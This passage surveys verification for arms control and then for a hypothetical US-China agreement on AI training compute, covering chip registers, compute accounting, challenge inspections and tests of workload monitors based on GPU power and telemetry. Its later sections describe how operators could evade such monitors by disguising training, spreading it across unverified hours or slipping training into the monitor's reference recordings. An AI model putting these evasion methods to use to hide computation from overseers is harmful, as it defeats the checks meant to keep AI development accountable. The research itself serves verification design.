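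Another way to avoid exposing warheads is to check that a site contains none. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes a field trial of this idea in Switzerland. According to Open Nuclear Network (2023), inspectors first compared the site with the host's diagram and found buildings that were missing from it. They also challenged the host's description of several buildings as auxiliary, and recorded two of these challenges with measurements and photographs. Real inspectors have to handle small discrepancies like these, and the team did so without a crisis. The inspectors then chose two bunkers to examine, but the hosts had prepared those two in advance, so the trial did not test whether random selection would find a hidden weapon.

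### Planted fakes and guided choices

In a real store, the host may try to influence what the inspectors choose. Kojić, Morić and colleagues (2021), in *Virtual Reality in Support of Nuclear Disarmament*, built a virtual weapons complex where researchers can study this. The player who starts the game sets what each container holds and can add fakes with no fissile material, and the other players do not know which ones are fake. A psychologist of magic helped with the design, because a dishonest host is much like a magician who wants a spectator to pick a particular card but feel free to pick any. People tend to choose whatever takes the least effort, and a host could exploit that with poor lighting, awkward shelves or a guard standing in the way.

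In an invented example, a bunker holds 20 containers, four of them fake, and inspectors may open three. If they choose at random, they have a 51% chance of finding at least one fake. If the host keeps three of the fakes at the back and the inspectors choose only from the ten containers nearest the door, the chance falls to 30%. The inspectors would probably not notice that anyone had guided them. Drawing serial numbers from a hat would prevent this, but the host could still cheat if it controlled what happened to a container after the draw.

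Students in Berlin used a prototype of the game in a course in 2020–21. The researchers were still using it to explore ways of deceiving inspectors when they wrote their paper, which shows how to test these tricks but not how often inspectors fall for them. Virtual exercises can easily repeat the same deception many times, which would be hard at a weapons plant, but they leave out practical problems such as peeling seals and tired escorts.

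Researchers have studied trust less rigorously than radiation. The British and Norwegian experts wrote in 2010 that any serious discussion of inspectors' confidence would need some way to measure it. From 2013 to 2015, King's College London ran controlled exercises with them at a Norwegian research reactor. *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (Allen, Bowen and colleagues, 2016) discusses six of the simulations, whose participants came from Britain, the United States, Russia, Germany, South Africa and Egypt. The mix of countries was unusually wide, but the data were qualitative. They can help explain why participants came to trust or distrust each other, but without scores from before and after an exercise, they cannot show how far practice changed anyone's mind. Even a rise in trust would be desirable only if the host deserved it.

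### What allies cannot rehearse

No participant in these exercises risked losing a war or a weapons secret to an enemy. Torland and Ipindovia invited their inspectors, and a host caught cheating would have faced little more than embarrassment. The participating governments also ran and reported on most of the exercises, and had reasons to call them useful. Plant argues that verification research helped the Labour government reassure members of its own party who disliked its decision to keep nuclear weapons. He does not think this was the only motive, but he points out that Britain's actual cuts to its arsenal have gone unverified.

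Rival states have tried parts of the process. In July 1989 American scientists measured radiation from a nuclear warhead on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on information barriers for material from dismantled weapons. British and Chinese weapons scientists held at least one exchange on verification, at Mianyang in China, about which almost nothing is public. None of this work led to a treaty that uses the procedures, and no rival states have carried out a full dismantlement exercise like the one in 2011.

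Scale is also untested. The Norwegian exercise took about a week for one bomb, with seals that were slow to place and check. At that pace, a single team would need about 19 years to follow a thousand warheads. A real regime would need several teams or faster methods, and either could introduce faults that did not appear in Norway.

Supporters of the exercises reply that they expose faults when little is at stake and train people before an agreement is politically possible. There is evidence for much of this. In Norway a peeling seal led to a recommendation about wall surfaces, whereas under a treaty it might have led to an accusation. Mayhew and colleagues stress that verification requires practical experience as well as expertise, and that there may not be time to acquire it once a political opening appears. The American inspectors for the INF Treaty had only about five months to prepare,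 and counting missiles is much simpler than following a warhead through a closed room. The American and British experts say that the technology and procedures for monitoring dismantlement take a long time to develop, so a government that waited for a treaty before starting would probably be too late.

The reply is weaker about cheating, because exercises with cooperative hosts reveal the faults that honest people run into, such as missing staff and vague rules. To find the faults that a cheat would exploit, organisers need to give some hosts secret orders to divert material and an incentive to succeed. Allies could do that now, without waiting for Russia or China. They would learn more about what their inspectors miss, though not how a rival would behave.

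## How arms-control inspection could work for an AI development agreement

There is no AI treaty for inspectors to enforce, so the clearest way to see which procedures would carry over is to apply them to a hypothetical agreement. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article in War on the Rocks, describes one between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute and let the other monitor it. Any run above that amount that was not declared and open to monitoring would break the agreement. With no cap on AI itself, each side could develop it as fast as it liked, but would give up the chance to surprise the other.

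Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A secretariat run jointly by the two governments would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for access when it found a discrepancy. Daley assumes, without trying to prove it, that both governments would want this deal. A government that expected a small lead in AI to become permanent would have no reason to warn its rival, even with verification.

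The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives the main technical reasons for monitoring compute. Developers need enormous amounts of it to train the most advanced models, and large amounts are hard to hide. Daley does not specify a threshold, so this example uses 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Writers on this subject measure computing power in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second when training at low numerical precision and half its theoretical speed. At that rate, a run at the threshold would take about 116,000 chip-days, or twelve days on 10,000 chips and nearly four months on 1,000.

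Eight procedures from earlier treaties could each do part of the work:

| Step | What it would establish | What it could expose | What it adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of chips and planned runs | A statement that inspectors can check | Each country's total computing power and where it is | Data exchanges under the INF Treaty and New START |
| Baseline count | Whether the declared racks hold what the register lists | The layout and equipment of data centres | INF baseline inspections |
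| Tags and seals | That the counted chips are still in place | Where chips go and how often they fail | IAEA seals and New START's numbered missiles |
| Continuous monitoring | That declared work accounts for the chips' time | The pace and methods of a laboratory's experiments | IAEA material accounting and the watch at Votkinsk |
| Short-notice visits | Whether a site still matches the latest register | What the site is doing that day | INF and New START visits |
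| Managed access | One fact about a run, without the rest | Whatever the safeguards fail to hide | Covered equipment at chemical plants and information barriers |
| Challenge inspection | Whether a suspected site holds undeclared chips | Military sites, and the accuser's sources | The Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Consultative commission | Whether an anomaly has an innocent cause | The technical details that explain it | The INF commission in Geneva |

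### Declaring and counting the chips

The most detailed rules to borrow are in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) aims to halt dangerous AI development, which goes far beyond the reference agreement, but many of its inspection rules could also serve the reference agreement. Each party would have 120 days to submit a register of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and would update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and how they connect. Before a monitored training run, the developer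 would have to show officials the code, the data and an estimate of the operations needed.

Such a register would also be a list of targets. The MIRI draft would gather chips into fewer places, partly to make them easier to disable if a party broke the agreement. A government that has seen Iran's nuclear sites bombed twice may consider that a reason to refuse. The reference agreement could leave chips where they are, but parties would still have to disclose their locations.

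The baseline count would test the register. Say a data centre declares 1,000 racks, and 20 of them hold more or better chips than the register says. If inspectors open 100 racks at random, the chance that they find at least one of the 20 is

$$1-\frac{\binom{980}{100}}{\binom{1000}{100}}\approx 0.88$$

The fraction is the number of ways to choose 100 racks that are all correct, divided by the number of ways to choose any 100. Opening 138 racks would raise the chance of finding a misdeclared rack to 95%. The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every misdeclared rack they open. If they recognised it half the time, the original 88% would fall to about 64%. If only five racks were misdeclared, a sample of 100 would include at least one just 41% of the time. The governments would therefore have to decide how many hidden chips matter before deciding how many racks to open, much as the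 IAEA defined a significant quantity of plutonium.

These figures cover only sites on the register. Inspectors could open all 1,000 racks in one building and be certain about that building, yet miss a banned run at an unregistered site in another city.

### Keeping track between visits

After the count, the parties would want to avoid repeating it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), proposes that inspectors count the chips and install security cameras to make sure they do not leave, which could start immediately. Later, chips could report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each reply would limit how far the chip could be from that server. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if a reply reaches the server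 within five milliseconds of the signal being sent, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, because anyone who extracted it could make another device answer in the chip's place.

The MIRI draft would also require a party to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and inspectors could watch the move. It would count a broken chip as a working one until officials had certified its destruction. Without that rule, an operator could explain missing chips by saying they had failed. INF inspectors watched the missiles explode for a similar reason.

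The register would also have to keep up with new production. The closest precedent is the monitoring at the Votkinsk factory gate, and the chip industry is unusually well suited to this approach because so few companies control production. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the most advanced AI processors, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China's growing chip industry is an exception. Because of TSMC's role, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would depend on factories in Taiwan, whose status they dispute. Scher and colleagues point out that IAEA inspectors already work in Taiwan under an arrangement with the United States, although Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

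### Accounting for the chips' time

Nuclear inspectors have experience watching sites continuously. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in place, and the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. A camera above a fuel pond shows whether the fuel has moved, but a camera in a data centre can't show what the racks are computing, because they look the same whatever the task.

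Scher and Thiergart propose compute accounting, which resembles the IAEA's material balance. The operator logs every job. Inspectors verify as much of the log as they can, then work out whether the unverified time would have been enough for a forbidden run. For example, 10,000 chips provide 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. If verified work accounts for 90% of that, 30,000 chip-days remain, about a quarter of what an undeclared run at the threshold would need. But an operator could finish such a run within four months by working on it only during unverified hours. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the unverified time across months. They would also have to add it up across sites, because new methods of distributed training allow several data centres to share one run.

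Inspectors could check a log entry by rerunning part of the declared job on trusted equipment to see whether the result matches. They could also make a forbidden training run impractical by restricting data transfer between groups of chips, since chips exchange far more data when they train a model than when they run a finished one. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips with fast links inside the group and a very slow link to the outside. Such a group could still answer users' questions but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. Like the neutron test for SS-20 missiles, this method relies on a physical difference that inspectors can check without seeing the secret contents. It would work for racks that the host declares for running finished models, though better methods of distributed training would make it less effective.

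### Visits and managed access

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors should be able to reach any registered cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. No host could remove 1,000 racks in that time, but an operator can stop a job and delete its files in minutes. Short-notice visits would therefore be good for checking the register, the seals and the monitoring equipment, but evidence about past computation would have to come from records that the host could not alter.

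The host would want to hide most of what its computers contain during a visit. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could examine code and data on site but could not remove any storage devices. A military data centre could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. That would make the agreement easier to accept, but if the automated tools were weaker than inspectors, a cheater would know to put an illegal run there.

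The reference agreement requires less than the MIRI draft does, which makes inspection easier. Inspectors would need to know whether a run was above 10²⁵ operations and whether its government had declared it. They would not need the code for its own sake. A device that examined the records and reported only "above" or "below" would be an information barrier for compute. But each side would suspect the other of tampering with it, as with the box that Britain and Norway built together.

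That suspicion would extend to the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the American research organisation RAND, names untrusted suppliers as a severe problem for monitoring features inside a chip. Chinese officials would have to rely on American designs, and American officials would have to rely on Chinese ones in data centres that use Chinese chips.

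All this equipment would have to meet Daley's requirement of "filterability", which means that the host can check what monitors collect and pass on. He wants experts to test how much a device reveals when someone queries it repeatedly and combines the answers with other data. Without such tests, he expects a cycle in which one government restricts access for fear of spying and the other, left with doubts, asks for still more access.

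### A site that nobody declared

Whether a challenge inspection is worth demanding depends on how large a hidden site would have to be. Scher and colleagues estimate how hard clusters of different sizes would be to find, and the time each would need for a run at the threshold follows from the earlier arithmetic:

| Hidden chips (H100s) | Time to complete a run of 10²⁵ operations | How hard the site would be to find |
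|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 28 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 12 days | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 116 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 3.2 years | Starting to be quite difficult |

At this threshold, the middle rows are the worrying cases. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A cheat could use one of these smaller data centres and finish a training run in a few weeks or months.

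Inspectors could also look for chips that are missing from the accounts, but available figures suggest this would be hard. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research group Epoch AI, which estimated that the world had 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. A 1% error in a count of 20.2 million would be about 200,000 chips, enough for 20 hidden clusters of 10,000. Large plutonium plants pose the same problem, because a small percentage error can amount to enough plutonium for many bombs. Epoch relied on public sources, and governments with the power to demand sales records would do better.

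Insiders may be a better source of evidence than satellites. The MIRI draft would protect whistleblowers and their families, offer them asylum, and void any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting a violation. Soviet and Iraqi insiders exposed secret weapons programmes, but only after those programmes had run for years, whereas a training run can be over in weeks.

If suspicion remained, the accuser would need access to the site. The MIRI draft models its challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, whereas the chemical treaty allows up to 108 hours after the team arrives. In the meantime, inspectors could check people and vehicles leaving the site. Each party could receive up to 20 such inspections a year.

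The draft agreement, though, is much weaker than its model, the Chemical Weapons Convention, on one important point. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the convention, the accused state has no veto. The draft would have to adopt that rule for its challenge inspections to have much effect.

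Andersson Sundén and colleagues would take the decision to inspect away from governments, because states have never used the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections. Unusual readings from a monitoring network would trigger a visit automatically, so nobody would have to make an accusation. Visits could become routine, as they did for the IAEA under the Additional Protocol. False alarms would also matter more. If the network monitored 500 sites and each site had a 1% chance of an innocent anomaly every month, it would trigger an average of 60 needless visits a year.

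### Disputes that outlast the run

Most anomalies would have innocent explanations, and a commission of engineers from both sides could resolve them in private. The MIRI draft gives an accused party 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain, while the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation. Even five days may be too long, because 10,000 chips could get almost halfway through a training run at the compute threshold in that time, before anyone had decided whether to inspect.

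In March 1990, the disputed missile at Votkinsk sat in a heated shed for eight days while the governments talked. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to pause the training run and seal the saved state of the model. The MIRI draft would let its technical body order a pause if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities. A pause would cost a company money and delay its work, so the reference agreement would need rules on how long it could last and what evidence would justify it. Without a pause, inspectors might prove a violation only after somebody had copied the finished model, and Daley notes that monitoring would then provide information but no warning.

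### How the published designs differ

The idea of learning from nuclear treaties in this detail goes back to Baker's 2023 study. He concluded that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments prepared for it. They would need ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and an early, incomplete inspection system that they could strengthen quickly when politics allowed. Later designs differ mainly in what they propose to do while the technology for such chip checks is missing.

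| Design | What it is for | Main evidence | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart (2024) | Locating chips, checking for large training runs and confirming tests of models | Physical access now, monitoring devices later | Governments willing to let inspectors in |
| Baker and colleagues (2025) | Checking rules on models, data and code | Six separate layers of evidence | Chips and sensors that can resist a hostile state |
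| Scher and colleagues (2025) | Halting progress towards superintelligence | Registered chips, resident inspectors and interviews with researchers | Political will that its drafters say does not exist |
| Krawec (2026) | Finding IAEA tools that AI could borrow | Public sources, company reports and inspections | Little for the first of these, a body with legal powers for the last |

Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often replace technology. If no device can yet verify what a chip is doing, more inspectors can monitor it on site. This is the quickest route to an agreement, but Coe and Vaynman's work implies that it is also the way of increasing monitoring most likely to exceed what the host will accept. Baker and colleagues focus more on technology that would require less access. Their six layers of verification are security features inside the chips, devices that tap the connections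 between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three could start soon, but many of the devices do not exist or have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

Baker and colleagues say that each layer, fully built, could verify compliance on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all of them. If each layer had a 50% chance of catching a violation, six independent layers would together catch 98% of violations. The rate would be lower for hidden chips, because nobody would have installed sensors or network taps at the site, and older chips may lack the security features. If only the three human layers could reach a hidden site, they would catch 88%, assuming they fail independently. They might not, since a government that has frightened its staff into silence may have defeated both whistleblowing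 and interviews.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and asks whether each could have an AI equivalent. The most feasible is a public database of news, research papers, company announcements and shipping information about AI. The IAEA has a similar internal system, which updates twice a day, and its analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day keeping it accurate. Voluntary reports by AI companies come next. A compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data centre is the least feasible of the three that Krawec discusses at length, because no organisation has the power to demand it, but the reference agreement can't work without it. The easier tools need less consent from companies and reveal less that a company would rather hide.

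Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they pay more attention to declared data centres than to hidden ones. Newer technical work has the same imbalance. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record evidence of how a cluster uses its chips, but puts the prevention of undeclared compute "fully outside" its scope. That limit is reasonable for one engineering paper, but a whole agreement with the same limit would repeat the mistake made in Iraq before 1991, when inspectors checked declared nuclear fuel at Tuwaitha and missed an undeclared weapons programme.

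A government that wanted the reference agreement soon could start with a register, human inspectors and cameras, and add devices as engineers showed that they worked. MIRI also proposes introducing its treaty in stages, starting with measures that build confidence and transparency, because the full version is not politically possible today.

### What the treaty data measure

Researchers at a sprint organised by the Alva Myrdal Centre in Sweden in April 2026 looked for patterns in the centre's database of arms control agreements. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used inspectors from the parties 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47% of the time. Institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors.

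Following this pattern, the United States and China would inspect each other, and a treaty with many members would need its own organisation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend such an organisation, with continuous monitoring as its main tool and visits as a backup. Daley's joint secretariat is a compromise between the two models. It has little precedent, but missile inspectors never had to inspect thousands of private companies' computers.

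They also found that all ten promises in the database not to interfere with national technical means came from bilateral treaties. Scher and colleagues, however, cite similar language in the multilateral Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The two groups may classify the clause differently. With only ten promises, reclassifying one clause would noticeably change the result.

Wan and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. The scores combine the number of mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of inspectors, whether inspections happen automatically, provisions on national technical means, and how much of a weapon's life the inspections cover. START I scored 58.7, New START 56.8, the INF Treaty 53.7, the 2015 Iran deal 48.8, and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.8. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher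 on average, with many exceptions. They think political symmetry explains the top scores better than the danger of the weapons does, because Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand inspections from each other.

These scores describe treaty texts and don't measure how well the inspections worked. New START would have the same score for 2019, when inspectors were counting warheads, and for 2022, when there were no inspections. The INF Treaty's score doesn't show that its inspectors had left long before the dispute over the 9M729. The researchers also chose the weights, giving the most to access and the number of mechanisms. An AI agreement could get a high score by listing every procedure in the first table, even if it had no way to find an undeclared site.

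### Objections to borrowing from arms control

NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, calls applying arms control's counting and capping of weapons to a general-purpose technology a "category error". In this view, the United States and China are competing over chips, factories, talent and energy, and arms control was never meant to manage that kind of competition. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who support inspections, concede part of this argument. Sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an inspector may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous.

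The reference agreement avoids that judgement because it counts operations, whatever their purpose. A large medical model would need a declaration just as a military one would. The forum post *If you can't trust then verify* argues for counting chips by comparing them to uranium and plutonium, a scarce input that accounts for most of the risk. Counting solves the practical problem, but China would learn from a declaration that an American company was training something very large, and perhaps little about whether to worry. Smaller runs can matter too. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, too few to require a declaration.

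NIPP also argues that China is behind in advanced models and chips and would gain by slowing others. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) stresses how much AI could add to a state's power. The reference agreement does not directly slow anyone, so the argument about slowing applies better to MIRI's treaty. But Daley accepts that a country confident in its lead has less to gain from exchanging warnings. If American officials think their lead will last, better inspectors will not persuade them to sign.

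Panda and McKeon complain that writers on AI conflate safeguards with arms control between rivals, and their complaint also applies to these designs. Krawec's tools come from the IAEA, which audits states that have promised not to build a weapon, whereas the reference agreement is between two rivals that would both keep developing AI. IAEA methods could help each government audit its own companies, but they would not settle whether to believe the other government's audit. The MIRI draft allows for this by letting the United States and China each run its own verification effort alongside the technical body, with full access to that body's information.

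Rules may also become outdated before officials finish writing them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that the chemical convention's procedures from 1997 still mostly work, while AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, similarly warn that AI laboratories can change global security faster than states can design regulations. In an emergency, the MIRI draft would let the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the two governments would have to approve the change. Arms-control inspection procedures have changed at a comparable speed before. The INF commission amended its memorandum on the factory gates 16 times between the end of 1989 and 2001, about once every nine months, while the treaty's limits stayed the same. Changing what a treaty restricts is much harder,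 because each side will ask who gains.

Good inspectors would be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers at leading AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. But 100 specialists at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, about 3% of the price of the chips in one data centre with 100,000 H100s. Many tasks, such as counting racks and checking seals, do not need an AI engineer. Independence may be harder to ensure than skill, because the best candidates would come from the companies they inspected and might expect to work there again.

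Monitoring could leak secrets, and the proposed safeguards would only partly prevent this. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to projects that use thousands of chips for months, examine every network tap and sensor closely, and require several parties to approve any enforcement through the devices. These measures would protect small companies and reduce accidental leaks, but a hostile state could still store years of legitimate reports for later analysis. Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable. Each government would therefore have to judge whether it would lose more from the leaks than from not knowing what its rival is training.

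Better algorithms are the most serious problem for an agreement based on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for four years, a model that now takes 10²⁵ operations to train would take 1.2 × 10²³, and 100 chips could train it in about two weeks. A fixed threshold would miss that training run, and a threshold that fell at the same rate would cover far more sites, many of them too small for satellites to find. Developers can also get new capabilities from a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers, which involves no new training run to declare.

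MIRI proposes restricting research as well as compute. It estimates that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 researchers, few enough for officials to interview them and track where they work. It acknowledges that a new approach to AI might need just a few researchers and ordinary computers, and inspectors would probably miss a project that small. Many scientists would object to these restrictions, which would turn an agreement to exchange warnings into a much more demanding treaty.

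Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as the threshold falls, the search for hidden sites fails first, while tracking new chips from the factory and monitoring declared ones remain feasible for longer. If the tracking worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when tracking began, because every new chip would be registered. Every chip sold before tracking begins makes that search harder, so the two governments have a reason to start counting chips before they agree on what to limit.

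## Tests of tools that check what AI chips are doing

Cameras and seals can show that a chip has not moved, but checking compliance with an agreement on training runs also requires knowing what the chip has computed. Workload verification means checking this from outside. It is possible in principle because training and inference use the hardware differently. In training, many chips process a batch of data, exchange results and update the model, repeating this cycle roughly once a second. In inference, a finished model processes each prompt in a short burst of heavy calculation (prefill). It then generates its answer piece by piece (decode), which depends more on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory. Requests arrive irregularly, so inference has no steady rhythm.

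*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) says that rules on training compute still rely on self-reporting because there is no technical way to verify training. Researchers tested several candidate methods in 2026, mostly on single chips.

### Rerunning the work

Recomputation gives the most detailed evidence. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, describes how two rival states could use it:

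1. Network taps copy the data passing through the cables of the operator's servers.
2. The taps send the verifier a hash of each record, a short code that would stop matching if anyone changed the record. The operator keeps the record itself.
3. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator loads the matching records into an isolated facility, which reruns the jobs and releases only an answer in an agreed form.

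If one job in a thousand broke the rules, rerunning 3,000 random jobs would have a 95% chance of including at least one that did. This assumes that the hashes cover every job and that a rerun always exposes a false record.

Rerunning a computation does not always reproduce the recorded result exactly, even when the record is genuine. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the answer slightly. The verifier has to allow for some difference, but a wide allowance makes a false record harder to detect. Roy Rinberg of Harvard has worked on a prototype that deals with this problem, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers. Even a clear mismatch could come from a software bug or a cosmic ray, so Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on how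 to investigate one.

In this design, each side builds its own processors for the sensitive steps and compares the results, so neither has to trust the other's chips. But both must trust the building's physical security, because they rely on guards, cameras and inspectors to make sure that nobody rewires the taps.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* places taps only where a data centre connects to the outside world. Taps there would make it harder for an operator to send out the results of a hidden job unnoticed. Additional taps between the servers could capture the calculations themselves. An earlier version, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), presents a design rather than a test. It specifies the device's architecture and estimates the cost of developing a demonstration.

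### Reports from the chip

Some recent chips have protected areas that can sign a report of which code and model they have loaded. A verifier who relies on such a report has to trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer and whoever looks after the signing keys. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that current versions give limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access and are usually impractical for the largest models, which need several terabytes of memory. An auditor and a company that answer to the same courts might accept these reports, but rival governments probably would not.

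Chips also produce routine readings that anyone running them can collect. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, sampled nine of them once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They needed no access to code, model or data, and collecting the readings did not measurably slow the work, whereas a more intrusive monitoring tool they cite makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long. Their classifier identified training with about 98% accuracy, but this fell to 43% against the most effective disguise. The operator also controls the chip that supplies the readings, so this method seems better suited to a cloud company watching its customers than to a state watching a rival.

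### Measuring power from outside

A sensor on the power cable avoids that problem, because the verifier can own it and only has to make sure nobody interferes with it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200, a newer chip than the H100. They recorded 17 AI models doing inference and three kinds of training, as well as 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier was 97% accurate on model families it had not been trained on. When training was disguised in one particular way, the classifier detected only 48–88% of it, but a second test that looked for each model update raised this to at least 98%.

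Measuring *how much* a chip has computed is harder, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work even a perfect meter might fail to exclude. Write *h* for the share of the machine's capacity that declared work uses, *r*₁ and *r*₂ for the lowest and highest plausible energy per declared operation, and *c* for the lowest energy per hidden operation. Let *u* be the uncertainty about energy for cooling and other overheads, spread over all the operations the machine could have done. As a share of capacity, the hidden work can be as large as

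$$\beta=\frac{h\,(r_2-r_1)+u}{c}$$

if it also fits into the time that declared work leaves free. In a made-up case with *h* = 0.5, declared operations costing between 0.8 and 1.2 units, *c* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.05, β is 50%. If the verifier could rerun the declared work and narrow its cost to between 1.00 and 1.04 units, β would fall to 14%.

In the worst case, hidden work on Nvidia A100 chips could amount to 116% of capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. There may be no real schedule that reaches that limit, but one that Kimpson and colleagues tried hid at least 41%. With the tightest restrictions, including reruns of the declared work under conditions the verifier had observed, the limit fell to 5.9%. A power meter alone is therefore a weak check on the amount of computation, but it is much better when combined with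 recomputation.

### 23.4 hours of current from one chip

The classifiers above learned from examples of training, so a new disguise might defeat them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a model only on permitted work. He clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The chip ran a small language model with 168 million parameters. Permitted work was prefill, decode and idle time, and prohibited work was training, either open or disguised in one of five ways.

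The monitor worked as follows:

1. Kimpson's software cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each by 25 features of the current's pattern, ignoring its overall strength.
2. It fitted a model to permitted work only. The model gives a high score to a window that differs from that work.
3. It set a threshold from separate recordings of permitted work, at a score that 5% of their windows exceeded.
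4. During continuous monitoring, a new window began every second. An alarm started when three of five consecutive windows were above the threshold.

The model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in each of five ways. For the continuous test, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training among permitted inference. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes, and the recording cut four of them short. The monitor detected the other 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. In 47 of the 188 cases, an alarm was already on when the episode began. He counted these as detections only where the monitor had flagged at most a fifth of the training-free windows between episodes.

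A conventional classifier that had learned from examples of training on the same chip also caught all 188. But a version that followed an earlier published design and was fitted to separate recordings caught only 0.6% of the best-hidden run, and it misclassified all the permitted prefill as training. With the new method, inspectors do not have to foresee each disguise, but the operator has to declare every kind of work, because an alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Ordinary calculations unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but does not prove a violation.

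The two main results are not equally strong. The 188 episodes came from a day of recordings he had set aside for testing, but they covered only one of the five disguises. The 99.9% figure covers all five but comes from recordings he used while developing the method. None of the disguises changed in response to the monitor, and he did not test the disguise that had reduced detection most in earlier studies.

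### When the reference is false

The monitor uses recordings of permitted work as its reference, and inspectors have to make them on the operator's chips. Kimpson found that faults in this reference can be obvious or hard to notice. When he left idle time out altogether, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time, which no inspector could overlook. He then left idle time out of the recordings that trained the model but kept it in those that set the threshold. The threshold rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes, and it raised no alarms on permitted work. An honest mistake by the inspectors could have had the same effect.

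A dishonest operator could make the monitor fail silently by running some training while the inspectors record. Kimpson added 18 windows of training (90 seconds) to the 340 windows that set the threshold, and the monitor then missed the best-hidden run completely. When training made up 7% of the data used to teach the monitor's model, the monitor no longer flagged a separate run that retrained a whole AI model.

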